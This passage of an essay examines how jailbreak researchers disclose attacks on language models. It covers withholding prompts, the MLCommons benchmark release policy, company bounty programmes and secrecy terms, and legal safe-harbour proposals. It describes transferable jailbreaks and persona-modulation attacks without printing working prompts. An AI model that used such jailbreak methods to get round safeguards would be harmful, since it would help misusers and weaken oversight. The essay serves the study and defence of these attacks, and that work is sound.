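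The argument is weaker when researchers apply it to a new and more powerful attack. A team that described one in June 2026 reused most of the 2023 defence, arguing that the marginal risk is small, the method is straightforward, and awareness does more good than silence. But it also reported that its attack beat the earlier ones it tried on well-defended models, for which someone who wants to misuse them is least likely to find a working jailbreak online.

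The same team planned to put its code and trained attack models online without restriction but withhold the prompts they had generated. Zou and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction without explaining it. The 2026 team's reason was that anyone can use a finished prompt without technical skill or computing power. This is a good reason to restrict prompts more than code, but it doesn't show that the code is safe to release.

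### What researchers hold back

The most common compromise is to describe the attack and keep the working prompts private. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (November 2023) described the general idea so that other researchers would know what kind of weakness the team had found. It left out the prompts and some details of how the team had produced them, to avoid making the attack easy to repeat. The team also informed the organisations whose models they had attacked.

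The researchers estimated that writing a successful attack of this kind by hand took one to four hours. Withholding the prompts might therefore have delayed a skilled reader who understood the general idea by only an afternoon, though it might have stopped someone less skilled entirely. It also prevented other researchers from rerunning the same prompts to check the published success rates.

Sharing the prompts on request reduces that drawback. *ADVERSA* (March 2026) left successful prompts out of both the paper and its online code, but offered full materials to researchers who wanted to replicate the work. The researcher did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models were tested, on the grounds that the general approaches were already well known and the tests had revealed no new technical flaw.

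Withholding the prompts doesn't fit very well with not warning the companies. The reason for withholding them was that their exact wording could give misusers practical help. If so, the wording could also have helped the companies, which might have blocked those prompts or trained against them, and a warning would have taken three emails.

Two months later, by contrast, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) withheld its full database of successful prompts from the public and shared it only with the affected companies. This gives the prompts to the people best placed to change the models, but it excludes outside researchers like those in Maryland and Pennsylvania who built early defences against GCG.

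*Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, a July 2026 paper on attacks against coding assistants, includes neither the exact prompts nor full records of the sessions. The researchers told the affected companies and took their harmful test requests from public sets, including AdvBench. For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), the researchers gave peer reviewers access to the code and a password for the sensitive results, which they had encrypted. Encrypting results this way lets a few independent people check a claim before it is published, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build a defence afterwards.

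Some researchers release attack code without treating it as a risk. The checklist in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The researchers answered "NA", explaining that they would release the algorithm's code but no model, and that their data came from public sources. Under the checklist's guidelines, "NA" means the paper poses no such risk. The answer is understandable because the question mentions data and models, not code, but it shows that a checklist intended to catch dangerous releases can miss attack code.

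*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a review of 50 papers on a different family of attacks and defences, found the same variety. Some researchers released their code openly, some delayed its release, and some included a statement about disclosure. Alotaibi and Ahmed decline to say who was right, but they think the field would benefit from a more uniform norm.

### A policy that doesn't start from openness

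MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, has written the most detailed policy of this kind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) sets it out. The policy governs only the consortium's own test of known jailbreaks on eight open-weight systems, but the reasoning applies more widely.

Maple and colleagues reject complete openness as the default. Before releasing anything, they consider how severe the harm could be, whether the attack transfers to other models, whether people could use it on a large scale, whether anyone can fix the weakness, and what further consequences might follow. They also ask whether the information only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Because nobody can undo a release, they judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm.

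MLCommons publishes overall scores, broad categories of attack, its scoring rules and its error rates. It withholds the prompts, templates and code, as well as the names of the attacks it used. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues give only one example of such access so far, a review of the attack programs by a member organisation.

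MLCommons is careful about releasing results as well as tools, since a table showing which model gives the most help with weapons would also be useful to someone choosing a model to misuse. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the systems. It scrutinised results on child sexual exploitation just as closely, but child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can attach margins of error. Its automatic judge currently labels 16.4% of harmful answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers harmful.

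MLCommons also has a reason for secrecy that the 2023 team did not have. Developers who obtain the test prompts can train their models to score well on them without making the models any safer. Protecting the test may be the better reason for withholding the attacks, because they all come from existing work and releasing them presumably adds less risk than releasing a new one. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench, another widely used test, instead requires people who submit attacks to make them public so that others can reproduce the results.

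### The 2023 release under that policy

The 2023 release does best on severity, since a jailbroken GPT-3.5 probably gave people misusing it little dangerous help that they couldn't find online. But the policy's test is the worst realistic harm, and nobody had checked whether the answers to the most dangerous requests would work. If a release can't be undone, researchers also have to consider its effect on later models.

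The other criteria count against releasing the code. The attack transferred to several closed chatbots, the program could keep producing strings for people to share, and there was no adequate fix.

Under this policy, Zou and colleagues could have published a general description of the flaw and overall success rates. They would have had to restrict the code, the strings and probably the details of the search to approved researchers. The policy might also have kept them from publishing the success rate for each named chatbot, which was the most useful part for a business choosing between chatbots.

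Every item on the MLCommons list concerns harm, which is a weakness. Maple and colleagues value scrutiny and reproducibility, but unlike Shevlane and Dafoe, they don't ask how many more people would work on a defence if the material were public. In 2023 the prospect of more people working on defences was the strongest reason for release. With controlled access, the groups in Maryland and Pennsylvania would have had to learn that the code existed, apply for it and wait for approval. They might still have produced their defences, but probably not within weeks.

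The lack of a fix is also harder to interpret than the list suggests. It is a reason to withhold the attack code, but when caution is the only remedy, it is also a reason to publish the finding. The MLCommons policy allows researchers to do both by publishing a weakness without the means of exploiting it.

### Reporting a jailbreak to a company

Researchers can warn a company first only if it has some way of receiving the warning. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attempts to warn three companies, with mixed results. OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its form in May 2026. Google did not reply to two reports made through its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic gave no meaningful response at first, and the researchers could find no other official route, so they emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared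 on the company's papers. The safety researchers promised to pass the report on.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and are better reported through its products, where a user can click "thumbs down" and choose a label. SpaceXAI provides an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

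OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for jailbreaks. Two of them are bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. These bounties are mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

| Programme | What it pays | Who can take part | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; sometimes less for partial success | Invited testers and accepted applicants | Nothing that the secrecy agreement covers, which includes all findings |
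| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | A bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | Anyone | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent but kept it private.

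According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic set up its more open programme after the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic invited security researchers to submit such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes, and published a draft scale for rating their severity. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop the scale, which considers how much a jailbreak lets people do, how broadly it does so, how easily they could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. The last criterion resembles the 2023 argument that other people would find the attack anyway.

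### The complaint about secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a tester should not publish a dangerous jailbreak before the company has had time to fix it. They object to agreements that last indefinitely and cover everything. Under such terms, the public and the government may never learn how often a company's safeguards fail or how long it takes to repair them. The companies also rate the severity of the reports themselves, by rules that they don't fully publish, although a serious rating makes their own product look bad. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the system well and has an interest in how it treats outside testers.)

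Companies might reply that a jailbreak can remain dangerous after they have fixed it, because it may still work on another company's model. That is a fair reason to keep the exact prompt secret for longer, but also to tell the other company about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear that the agreements allow that disclosure.

The 2023 attack would have fitted badly into a programme of this kind. Its most important property was that one string could work on several companies' chatbots. If the team had submitted it to one company under today's strictest secrecy terms, they might not have been free to warn the other three. They would have needed permission to release the code, and also to warn the public that refusals were unreliable, which was the best reason for publishing anything.

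Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Testers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could inform governments and other affected companies at any time. In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive each report, rate it by a common standard, warn every affected company at once and later help the researcher publish. Companies would fund the rewards.

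### Legal protection and shared reporting

Testers also need some assurance that a company won't punish them for what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a proposal from March 2024, asks companies to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the company would not close their accounts for that research. The proposal would not let a company be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

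Account suspensions hinder this research. OpenAI suspended the account of the team that described a new automatic attack in June 2026, although it had granted the team access for this kind of research. The team then avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and tested another company's model instead. When this happens, the public learns less about the most widely used models than about models from less strict companies.

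American law gives researchers limited reassurance. Lent and colleagues point out that the protection for good-faith security research comes from the Justice Department's guidelines for prosecutors, which the department updated in 2022, rather than from a statute. The guidelines also don't stop a company from suing.

These protections would have made only a modest difference in 2023. The team searched for its strings on open-weight models, which required no company's permission, and needed access to closed chatbots only to test them. The legal promise would also have applied only if the team followed established disclosure practices, and a few days' notice might not have been enough.

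Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free, shared tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems to CERT/CC. It is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond. If CERT/CC applied its usual 45-day disclosure deadline to a discovery like the one in 2023, the companies would get advance notice but could not keep the finding secret indefinitely. CERT/CC would still leave the researchers to decide whether to release the code.
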